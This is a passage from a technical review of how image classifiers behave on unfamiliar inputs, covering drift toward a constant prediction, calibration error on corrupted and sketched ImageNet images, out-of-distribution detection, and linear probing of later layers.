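In an invented example, three quarters of the training pictures show cats and the rest show dogs. The last layer has a bias of 1.10 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". Without any contribution from the features, these biases give probabilities of 75% and 25%. For a typical dog photograph, the features subtract 3 from the "cat" output and add 3 to the "dog" output. The table shows how the prediction changes as the features' contribution weakens.

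| Strength of the image's contribution | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 0% | 25% |

At 10% strength, the features still favour "dog", but the bias towards cats outweighs them and the network gets the answer wrong.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) described an earlier sign of the same behaviour in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They reported that the features of unfamiliar inputs gather around a single point, provided the inputs are not too large, and they used distance from that point to detect such inputs. The mechanism would explain this, because features that contain little information about the image should all be similar.

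### What the theorem covers

Kang and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified network with L layers:

f(x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} … σ(W₁x) …)

The network has ReLU activations and no biases. It separates two classes, labelled −1 and +1, and every input vector has norm at most 1. Training uses the exponential loss and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and continues until the loss approaches zero. The proof also assumes that a smaller network could fit the training data.

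Under these conditions, earlier theory shows that training tends towards the smallest weights that still classify every training example with a margin of at least 1. In deep and wide networks, such weights are nearly rank one, which means that each layer responds almost entirely to one direction. Training images must produce large features along the way, or the network could not reach the required margin. For unfamiliar images, the theorem gives an upper limit. If their features at some layer have an average length of at most ε along that layer's special direction, then the average size of the output is at most about

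C₀(ε + C₂^(−1/L) √((L+1)/L))

where C₀ and C₂ are constants.

The theorem assumes that the features of unfamiliar images miss the special direction, and derives what follows. That assumption is a hypothesis that depends on the experiments for support, so the theorem is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it might seem.

The limit is also too loose to force unfamiliar images to have smaller outputs than training examples. As the number of layers grows, the second term in the brackets approaches 1, and C₀ is at least 1 in this setting, so the limit ends up no lower than the margin of 1 that every training example must reach. An earlier line of the proof has a tighter expression, with 1 subtracted under the square root, which does approach zero. The idea may well be sound for deep networks, but the final formula does not show this.

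Another result applies when a single bias is added to the last layer. After training, this bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the examples closest to the decision boundary. It resembles the OCS if those examples have the same mix of labels as the full training set, but they may not.

*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), a study of networks that learn one task after another, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It considers networks in neural collapse, a state late in training where the features of each class bunch tightly around their average. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the average features of an unfamiliar class then shrink to zero and the output becomes as uncertain as possible. But one definition of unfamiliar data in the paper already requires its features to be at right angles to those of the known classes, so the crucial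 step is an assumption, as in the theorem above.

Neither theory closely describes an ImageNet classifier. A ResNet-50 separates many classes, has biases and normalisation layers, and stops training well before its loss reaches zero.

### The ImageNet check

Kang and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and restricted ImageNet to the 200 classes in ImageNet-R. Their main comparison of OOD scores with distances to the OCS included ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. In an appendix, they repeated their analysis of the mechanism, which covers the length of the signal at different layers, its alignment with the weights, and the output that the biases produce alone. They conclude that the trends from CIFAR-10 and MNIST "seem to transfer to the ImageNet models".

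So the trend goes in the same direction for the ImageNet models. This is stronger evidence than a retest that changed only the scale, because the type of shift also changed, from rotation and noise to drawings and other renditions. The trend therefore can't depend entirely on small images or artificial distortions.

The ImageNet results cannot establish the form of the drift, because ordinary photographs, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch give too few points for a curve. ImageNet-C would have allowed a closer comparison, but it was not among the datasets. Kang and colleagues present the appendix results as plots, without a numerical estimate of the effect, so its size cannot be compared either.

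ImageNet-R includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so the two test sets are not fully independent. The check also used a single architecture, from the same family as the ResNet-20 in the CIFAR-10 experiments, so the agreement may partly reflect what ResNets have in common. Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks with no normalisation, batch normalisation and layer normalisation, but they compared these only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a four-layer network and AlexNet.

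Even for one architecture, the training method may matter, so a result from one ResNet-50 recipe may not apply to another. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different recipes, including MixUp and CutMix, which blend or splice training images. It measures the average length of their features and how much that length varies, among other properties. In its experiments with a vision transformer, methods that use particular patterns of activation to detect unfamiliar images became much less reliable.

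### Using the drift to abstain

If a network's predictions drift towards a known output, its designers can try to choose that output. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task in which a correct label earns 1 point, a wrong label loses 4, and abstaining earns 0. A label with probability *p* of being correct earns p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 points on average, so answering beats abstaining only when *p* is above 80%.

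One kind of network learned to predict the reward for each possible action. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction for any label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points, compared with 0 for abstaining. A network that drifts towards this optimal constant solution (OCS) should therefore abstain more often as images become less familiar. An ordinary classifier doesn't have this tendency, because its training labels never include "abstain".

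The reward-predicting networks abstained more as the shift increased, while the ordinary classifiers almost never abstained. Both earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting networks earned more on shifted ones, and their lead grew with the shift. They also came fairly close to an oracle, a classifier with its confidence adjusted on the shifted test data and the best possible threshold for abstaining. Kang and colleagues wanted to show that the choice of loss affects behaviour on unfamiliar images, and they say their method is probably not the best available.

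These experiments used CIFAR-10, OfficeHome (pictures of household objects in several styles) and two BREEDS datasets, which test a network on new subtypes of familiar classes, such as an unseen breed of dog. They did not include ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R. OfficeHome is the most similar to these because its test images include clip art and other artwork. With 200 classes, the constant reward for any label would be even lower, at −3.975 points, but the benefit would still depend on how far the predictions drift.

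### Where the pattern fails

An earlier workshop version by Kang, Setlur and colleagues had the more guarded title *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*. The published version describes two exceptions.

Adversarial digits, which are MNIST images altered to fool the network, are one exception to this drift. They have a higher OOD score than ordinary digits, but the network's predictions on them were further from the optimal constant solution (OCS), and the signal was stronger at every layer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the adversarial changes align the features more closely with the weights, while noise and rotation have the reverse effect.

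The other exception arose from impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, rather than from an adversary. When photographs of faces were blurred, the predictions of a network that estimated age from them drifted towards the OCS. With impulse noise, the predictions moved away from the OCS and the features grew. The predicted ages also rose. The network may have learned to treat uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles, in which case it would treat noise as strong evidence of old age.

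That explanation is a guess, but it points to a wider limitation, which is that the signal may grow when unfamiliar images exaggerate a feature the network learned to use. A bold black outline in a cartoon could have this effect on a network that responds strongly to edges. Average results for ImageNet-R cannot rule this out for particular styles, because weaker signals from paintings or toys could offset stronger ones from cartoons.

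### Networks that become more confident far from the data

A theorem seems to contradict the hypothesis. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU network assign it to some class with confidence arbitrarily close to 100%.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. Multiplying an input *x* by a growing factor α moves it outwards along a straight line, which eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the raw output for class *k* is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. As α grows, the class with the largest ⟨v_k, x⟩ increases its lead over every other class at a constant rate, so its probability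 approaches 1. The theorem requires only the mild condition that no two classes have the same v_k in such a region. It covers a ResNet-50 because batch normalisation is a fixed linear adjustment once training has finished.

The simplified network of Kang and colleagues behaves this way. It has no biases, so doubling the input doubles the output. If an unfamiliar image produces a gap of only 0.1 between the outputs for two classes, the confidence is 52%. Making the image 100 times brighter would raise the gap to 10 and the confidence to above 99.99%. Their theorem avoids the problem by limiting the length of the input to 1, whereas the proof by Hein and colleagues relies on inputs of unlimited size.

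Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to real images, because an image's brightness has a limited range. But their experiments with real images give some support to the idea of drift. The table shows the average confidence of normally trained networks, which is the probability they gave to their top class.

| Test images | Network trained on MNIST | Network trained on CIFAR-10 |
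|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| Images from other datasets | 49.2% to 82.1% | 73.8% to 80.0% |
| Smoothed noise | 46.3% | 82.5% |
| Noise adjusted to maximise confidence | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Confidence fell on all the other datasets, but it stayed far above the 10% that full reversion to the OCS would give. The drift also did not always grow with the shift, since the CIFAR-10 network was more confident on noise than on photographs of unfamiliar things, although noise is surely less like its training data. How far confidence falls compared with accuracy is a question of calibration.

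Some counterexamples remain even when pixels are limited to their valid range. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. When they then clipped the pixel values to the valid range, more than 98% of the images still received over 95% confidence. Clipping after scaling by 8.1 sets about 88% of the colour values to their maximum, which leaves a nearly white picture with darker specks. Such pictures are valid inputs, although an ordinary collection of images would contain few of them.

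The two findings are therefore compatible. The theorem concerns the limit as an input moves along a line away from the data, while Kang and colleagues report averages over recognisable pictures. A network can be less certain about most sketches and still be certain about images constructed or brightened to produce high confidence. *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (2025) gives a more recent example of synthetic inputs, far from the training data, that a network classifies with high confidence.

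*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this weakness by adding an extra class to the output, and proves that confidence in the original classes can then no longer become arbitrarily high. In ReLU networks, the extra class becomes the most probable one far from the data.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) offer another way to reconcile drift and divergence in *Exactness at Inference*. They argue that a network's predictions tend towards a constant when its outputs are probabilities, its activations pass through normalisation layers and its inputs have many dimensions. Predictions from networks without these properties, such as a small one that predicts an unbounded number, continue along a straight line.

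The fact that probabilities cannot exceed 1 can't be the whole explanation. A prediction of 1 for a single class is as far from a balanced OCS as possible, and the theorem by Hein and colleagues leads to that kind of prediction.

An experiment in the same paper also shows that outputs can level off without reverting to the OCS. Rocha and colleagues trained a small network with sigmoid activations, which flatten out for large inputs, to compute x² for values of *x* between −3 and 3. Outside that range, its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. If the training values of *x* are evenly spread, the OCS is the average of x², which is only 3. Evidence of reversion therefore has to include where the outputs end up as well as whether they become more alike.

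### Transformers and pretrained models

Since 2024, several studies have examined parts of this account in newer network types. Müller and Hein (2025) challenge it most directly in *Mahalanobis++*, a study of 44 ImageNet models, including vision transformers and models pretrained on much larger datasets. Earlier work had found that unfamiliar images usually have smaller features than familiar ones. Müller and Hein conclude that this does not hold in general. In some widely available pretrained models, the features of unfamiliar images are larger.

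Their result does not refute the mechanism, however, because they measured a different quantity. They measured the length of the feature vector φ just before the final layer, while Kang and colleagues measured Wφ, the signal after multiplication by the weights. A long feature vector that points in a direction the weights ignore still contributes little to the output. The unfamiliar images also differed, since most showed objects or textures from outside ImageNet's classes rather than renditions of familiar objects. The result does rule out using short feature vectors as a general sign that an ImageNet model has been given an unfamiliar image, although pictures with little variation, such as plain black ones, often did have short feature vectors.

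The same study indicates how incomplete the drift is in large models. One way to flag unfamiliar images is to reject those whose top class has a low probability. Müller and Hein set the threshold for each model so that 95% of ordinary ImageNet images passed. On average across the 44 models, 52.7% of the unfamiliar images also passed. The figure was 72.0% for a ResNet-50 and 27.0% for the best model, a large pretrained transformer. If the predictions had fully reverted to the OCS, the top class would have had a probability of about 0.1% and almost none of the unfamiliar images would have passed.

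Many vision transformers apply layer normalisation just before the final classifier. This step shifts and rescales each feature vector so that its *d* entries have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes its length √d for every image, before a learned adjustment. In a small transformer trained on MNIST, with *d* = 128, *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reports an average length of 12.67, close to √128 ≈ 11.3. Across three training runs, this length varied by 1%, while the length before normalisation varied by about 16%.

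*GEODE* (2026) proposes a detection method based on feature length, but reports that the final normalisation removes most of the variation the method needs. Using features from before that step did not solve the problem in a transformer trained on CIFAR-10, although this network was also a poor classifier, with 74% accuracy on ordinary images.

The simplest version of the mechanism requires the final features to shrink, which they cannot do in these transformers. They can still turn away from the directions that the weights amplify, which would also reduce Wφ. Kang and colleagues' results for small networks with layer normalisation are consistent with this, but those networks were not transformers. For a large vision transformer on ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R, it would be better to measure the alignment between features and weights than feature length. Layer normalisation also cancels most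 changes of scale, so a transformer is not a piecewise linear function and the proof of the theorem by Hein and colleagues does not apply to it.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, studied a different kind of transformer, which makes predictions from tables of data and receives the labelled examples as part of its input. Their method for detecting harmful shifts relies partly on the idea that such a model is less certain of its predictions on shifted data. But their theorem guarantees detection only very far from the familiar data, and its main condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets where they checked it. ImageNet-Sketch may similarly be too close to ImageNet for an argument about extreme distance to apply, even though it is unfamiliar enough to cause many errors.

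### What pretraining changes

Pretraining may also change which constant a model drifts towards. The evidence comes from later work on language models by the same first author. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took Llama 2 7B, which had already been trained on a large amount of text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller, more specific dataset) to answer questions. The model already had some knowledge of the topics of some questions but not of others.

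Their hypothesis is that a model can't learn much about the unfamiliar questions one by one, so it learns the best blanket response to all of them:

P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples

where sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example *i*. This is the formula for the OCS, applied to part of the training data instead of all of it. When the model later gets an unfamiliar question, it should fall back on the same response.

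In one experiment with multiple-choice questions, the correct answers to the familiar questions in the training data were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The answers to the unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly for one model, but were half B and half C for another. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% each for B and C. An OCS based on all the training answers would have given A and D some probability in both models.

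In an experiment with trivia questions, one model was fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. A control model was trained on equally many "I don't know" answers, but these were not tied to unfamiliar questions, and its rate of "I don't know" did not depend on familiarity. An answer's overall frequency in the training data was therefore not enough to make it the fallback for unfamiliar questions.

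The pattern also held for reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards instead of target answers. With four options, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a blind guess averaged −1.75 points. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, it increasingly abstained. This resembles the earlier abstention experiments with images, except that the fallback now depended on the rewards for unfamiliar examples.

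Kang and colleagues contrast these results with those for networks without pretraining, whose constant prediction reflects all the training data. If image models behave like language models here, a classifier pretrained on web images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet would drift towards the labels of the ImageNet photographs that were still unfamiliar after pretraining. The frequencies of those labels may differ from those in the full training set, so a test on ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R that measured only the distance to the ordinary OCS could miss or underestimate the drift.

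## Confidence and calibration on unfamiliar images

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its top class. In a well-calibrated classifier, confidence matches accuracy, so about 70% of the labels it assigns with 70% confidence are right. Confidence tends to fall on unfamiliar images, as expected if the classifier's outputs drift towards the optimal constant solution (OCS), but accuracy usually falls too. If accuracy falls further than confidence, the classifier becomes more overconfident even though it is less certain.

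### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the test images into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of images in bin *b* and n is the total. The next table gives an invented three-bin example for a network tested on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 sketches.

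| Test images | Confidence bin | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | low | 200 | 40% | 35% | 5 |
| | middle | 300 | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| | high | 500 | 95% | 90% | 5 |
| Sketches | low | 500 | 35% | 15% | 20 |
| | middle | 300 | 65% | 40% | 25 |
| | high | 200 | 90% | 65% | 25 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5% on the photographs and 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 25 + 0.2 × 25 = 22.5% on the sketches. Average confidence falls from 76.5% on the photographs to 55% on the sketches, but accuracy falls further, from 70% to 32.5%. The network's average confidence is therefore 22.5 points too high on the sketches, compared with 6.5 points on the photographs.

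A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. As Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a model that returns the class frequencies for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions contain no information about the image.

The number of bins also affects the result. Even a perfectly calibrated network gets an ECE above zero, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. With 400 images per bin, this variation produces an ECE of about 0.8 × √(0.25/400), or 2 percentage points. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that the more accurate models in one family had higher or lower ECE than the rest depending on the number of bins. Differences of one or two percentage points between studies are therefore weak evidence of a difference in calibration.

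### The same corruptions on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Ovadia and colleagues compared small and large images directly by applying the same 16 corruptions, at five strengths, to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. They used a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For MNIST, they used a small convolutional network and rotated the digits or moved them sideways by increasing amounts.

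The study compared a plain network with several methods meant to improve its confidence estimates. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, chosen using held-out ordinary images, which changes the confidence but not the predicted class. An ensemble averages the probabilities from ten separately trained networks. Dropout switches off random parts of one network and averages its predictions over many trials. Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages predictions over samples from those ranges. Two methods that need less computation apply dropout or SVI to the last layer only.

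On all three datasets, calibration worsened as the shift grew stronger, whatever the method. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE across the corrupted versions of each test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
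| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Last-layer dropout | 13.6% | 29.2% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Last-layer SVI | 13.5% | 27.5% | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| SVI | 6.4% | 18.7% | not reported | not reported |

For the plain networks, the lower quartile was 5.7% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the upper quartile was much higher on CIFAR-10. Mild corruptions thus did similar harm on both, while severe ones did more harm on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that ImageNet networks are less confident to begin with, which leaves less room for overconfidence.

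Ensembles helped more consistently, cutting the median ECE by 71% on CIFAR-10 and 69% on ImageNet. An ensemble can help because its members' predictions tend to differ more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. If two CIFAR-10 networks each assign 90% probability to a different class, their average assigns only about 46% to either. To test whether the advantage came from extra capacity, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single CIFAR-10 networks. The wider networks were no better calibrated under medium or strong shift. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble.

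Ovadia and colleagues describe the order of the methods as consistent between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and their figures mostly support this. The clear exception is last-layer dropout, which by upper quartile moves from last of the six shared methods on CIFAR-10 to third on ImageNet, while the other five keep the same order. By median, ensembles and dropout also swap first and second place. The researchers tuned each method's settings on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, which may have contributed to these changes.

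Results on MNIST were a poor guide to results on the other datasets. Stochastic variational inference (SVI) had the lowest accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits but the best Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) under strong shift. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than ensembles and dropout, and Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get working on ImageNet.

*TrustMix* (2026) gives further evidence that rankings can hold from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. The method adjusts a trained model's confidence using only ordinary images. Under the most severe corruptions, it had the lowest or tied for the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The ImageNet models included a ResNet and a vision transformer. Other methods sometimes did better on the likelihood of the correct labels.

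### Calibration on sketches and renditions

The corruptions above are synthetic shifts. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) reports an ECE for a standard ResNet-50 of 22.3% on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch and 8.8% on the new photographs in ImageNet-V2.

Temperature scaling reduced these errors by 28% on the sketches and 45% on the new photographs. Its effect also weakened under stronger shift in Ovadia and colleagues' results, where it reduced the upper quartile of ECE by a smaller share than the median on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A temperature chosen on ordinary photographs corrects for overconfidence on those photographs, but sketches need a larger correction.

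Salvador and colleagues estimated the larger correction without labelled sketches. They pixelated ordinary photographs to different degrees and found the best temperature for each degree. For the sketches, they used the temperature from the pixelated set on which the network's average confidence was closest to its average confidence on the sketches. This lowered the ECE to 10.7%, so synthetic damage can help correct confidence on a natural shift.

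Two earlier methods, CPCS and TransCal, reweight ordinary images to make them statistically more like the test images. They improved calibration on heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs (ImageNet-C) but not on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, they raised the ECE to 38.8% and 52.2%, far higher than without recalibration.

*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested four vision transformers on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. *Prompting without Panic* (Hebbalaguppe, Kandar and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images paired with text. CLIP can classify an image without training on ImageNet by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a frog".

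| Model | ECE on ImageNet validation | ECE on ImageNet-R | ECE on ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 3.7% | 7.7% | 17.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 3.6% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| ViT-L/32 | 2.5% | 4.9% | 15.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 2.4% | 4.8% | 15.0% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 3.8% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 2.1% | 3.6% | 5.0% |

In vision transformer (ViT) names, B and L stand for the base and large sizes, and the number is the width in pixels of the patches the model divides an image into.

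The four transformers without text training were much worse calibrated on sketches than on photographs, but their calibration error increased only slightly on ImageNet-R. ViT-B/16 had a lower ECE on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-V2 (7.4%), although ImageNet-V2 contains only ordinary photographs. ImageNet-R's smaller and more distinct set of classes may explain part of this. ImageNet-200 would be a fairer baseline, but Mukhoti and colleagues used the full validation set.

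CLIP's calibration changed less. The ViT-B/16 version's accuracy fell 20.6 points, from 66.7% on ImageNet photographs to 46.1% on sketches. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it must have fallen by at least 13.5 points. But this is weak evidence that calibration holds under distribution shift, because CLIP's web training data probably included many drawings. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an ImageNet network misclassified them, the ResNet-50 version had an ECE of 21.3%.

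Attempts to make CLIP more accurate can also undo its good calibration. Test-time prompt tuning adjusts the text prompt for each image to make the model's predictions more certain across altered copies of that image. With CLIP ViT-B/16, it raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 1.4 points but increased the ECE from 5.0% to 16.1%. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues' method, which adds descriptions of each class to the prompt and changes the tuning objective, lowered the ECE to 8.6%, still higher than without tuning.

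Averaging CLIP's raw outputs over four wordings of the prompt similarly raised the ECE on ImageNet-Sketch, to 9.7%, with almost no change in accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles of separately trained networks help, but that benefit therefore does not extend to every kind of averaging. Calibration after such changes is still being studied. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) both test on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

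Some models are far worse calibrated on sketches than any in the table. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports ECEs above 55% on ImageNet-Sketch before correction, and often below 15% after it. The uncorrected ECEs are too far from the 22.3% that Salvador and colleagues report for the choice of bins to explain the difference. The models or their training probably differed, and no single figure describes how overconfident ImageNet classifiers are on sketches.

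### Larger models

Earlier work had suggested that larger and more accurate networks were worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues tested this on 180 models from 16 families. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, larger models within most families did have slightly higher expected calibration error (ECE), especially after temperature scaling. On corrupted photographs the trend reversed for most families, and larger models stayed better calibrated as the corruption became more severe.

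This differs from the result for CIFAR-10, where doubling a network's filters made no difference. But the models here varied much more in size. The largest in one ResNet-based family had 37 times as many parameters (learned numbers) as the smallest.

Results on ImageNet-R largely matched those on ordinary photographs. If no other model was both more accurate and better calibrated than a given model on ImageNet, the same was true on ImageNet-R. The vision transformers that Mukhoti and colleagues tested also fit the trend, although the gains varied. Moving from the base to the large size lowered the ECE on ImageNet-Sketch by 2.5 points with 32-pixel patches but only 0.5 points with 16-pixel patches. Both large models still had an ECE of about 15%.

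Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, fine-tuned 100 pretrained models with 3 million to 600 million parameters. They tested each model on a kind of image left out of fine-tuning, such as art or clip art. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and larger pretraining datasets also lowered it.

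These tests resemble ImageNet-R, but they had fewer classes, and some of the models' fine-tuning data included cartoons or sketches. The trend also had exceptions, including MLP-Mixers, a model family without convolutions that was among the best calibrated in Minderer and colleagues' study.

The two studies also differ on the effect of pretraining data. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one model pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, their ECEs on ordinary ImageNet photographs were 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. The two studies' results are compatible if more pretraining data mainly improves calibration on unfamiliar images.

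### When shift improves calibration

Some recent models become better calibrated under distribution shift, reversing the usual trend. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with a ResNet and two older transformers. The newer models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. As corruption increased, both their accuracy and their ECE fell. On ImageNet-V2, their ECE was 2.2 to 3.7 points lower than on ordinary photographs, while the older models' ECE was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher.

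In both groups, the shift raised confidence relative to accuracy. Suppose a newer model has 80% confidence and 88% accuracy on ordinary photographs, and 66% confidence and 68% accuracy on damaged ones. Its confidence is 8 points too low on the ordinary photographs but only 2 points too low on the damaged ones. Minderer and colleagues had already seen this pattern in one model family and attributed it to label smoothing, a training method that discourages extreme confidence. After temperature scaling, that family's ECE rose with shift, as the others' did.

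Correcting the underconfidence can therefore worsen calibration on corrupted images. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary photographs from 9.4% to 1.6%, but on ImageNet-C it raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at severity four and 3.4 at severity five. Hekler and colleagues did not test ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, so it is unclear whether these models would also become better calibrated on drawings.

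### Detecting new objects in familiar and unfamiliar styles

Researchers also use confidence and similar scores to detect and reject images of objects outside a network's classes. They often measure detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one. Detectors now score close to the maximum on the most common tests for CIFAR-10 networks. Mukhoti and colleagues cite an AUROC of over 99.5% for a vision transformer distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. Their best transformer reached 91.4% on an equivalent test for ImageNet. When detectors are nearly perfect on the small test, we can learn little from it about which will be best on the larger one.

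*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including nearly 40 methods and combinations on the full set of ImageNet classes. No single method was always the best, so ranking first on CIFAR-10 does not reliably predict ranking first on ImageNet, though the rankings may still agree somewhat further down.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder test, called full-spectrum detection, in which ImageNet-R images count as familiar. A detector should accept a painting of a goldfish, because "goldfish" is an ImageNet class, and reject a photograph of an object that belongs to no ImageNet class. The harder test was a significant challenge for every method they tried. Training on altered images helped on both this test and the standard one.

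This is difficult because detectors respond to style as well as content. In *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), detectors scored ImageNet-R images as even less familiar than photographs of objects from new classes. A threshold loose enough to accept most ImageNet-R images would therefore also accept most of those photographs. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) extends this kind of test to ImageNet-Sketch, whose images it treats as shifted examples of known classes.

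A detector's purpose determines whether it should accept every rendition. *ImageNet-OOD* distinguishes detecting new classes from detecting likely failures. A perfect detector of new classes would accept all of ImageNet-R, but a perfect failure detector would accept only the shifted images that the network classifies correctly. A standard ResNet-50 gets most of ImageNet-R wrong, so its failure detector should reject most of that test set.

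### Which findings carried over

| Finding on small images | Result at ImageNet scale | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger corruption worsens calibration | Also true on ImageNet-C for older networks, but severe corruption does less harm; newer underconfident models improve | direction, for older networks |
| Ensembles improve calibration under corruption | They cut the median ECE by 69%, compared with 71% on CIFAR-10 | direction and approximate size |
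| Temperature scaling helps proportionally less under stronger shift | Also true on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-Sketch | direction |
| SVI is best under shift on MNIST | Already behind on CIFAR-10 and hard to use on ImageNet | nothing |
| Wider networks are no better calibrated under shift | Larger models are usually better calibrated, over a much wider range of sizes | nothing |
| One detector performs best on CIFAR-10 | No detector is best on every dataset | not the winner; the rest of the order is unclear |

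The ensemble result is the closest match in size, but it comes entirely from corrupted photographs. Ovadia and colleagues did not test their ensembles on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. CPCS and TransCal failed on sketches, which is a reason not to assume that ensembles would bring the same benefit on either dataset.

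## What happens in the later layers of small and large networks

A network's confidence and calibration depend on the features its layers compute. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the later layers discard information that would help with other kinds of images. In tests with larger images and more classes, this loss is often much smaller at ImageNet scale.

### Linear probing

A linear probe measures how useful one layer's features are for a classification task. Researchers freeze a trained network's weights, run labelled images through it and record the activations at the chosen layer. They then train a linear classifier to predict the labels from those activations alone. Repeating this for every layer shows how accuracy changes with depth.

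The images can come from the network's own training dataset or from a different one, in which case the probe learns the new dataset's labels. For example, a CIFAR-10 network has no output for "castle", but a probe may still recognise castles from the network's features.

In the studies below, this second kind of result is called OOD accuracy, though "transfer accuracy" is a clearer name. It differs from the usual accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R, where the network classifies unfamiliar images without further training.

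### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) probed three kinds of networks: multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have only fully connected layers; VGGs, which are plain stacks of mostly convolutional layers; and ResNets. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs. All the networks were overparameterised, meaning they had far more parameters than the task required.

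Probe accuracy on the classes in the training dataset rose through the early layers and then levelled off. Masarczyk and colleagues called the early layers the extractor and the rest the tunnel, with the boundary at the layer where the probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy.

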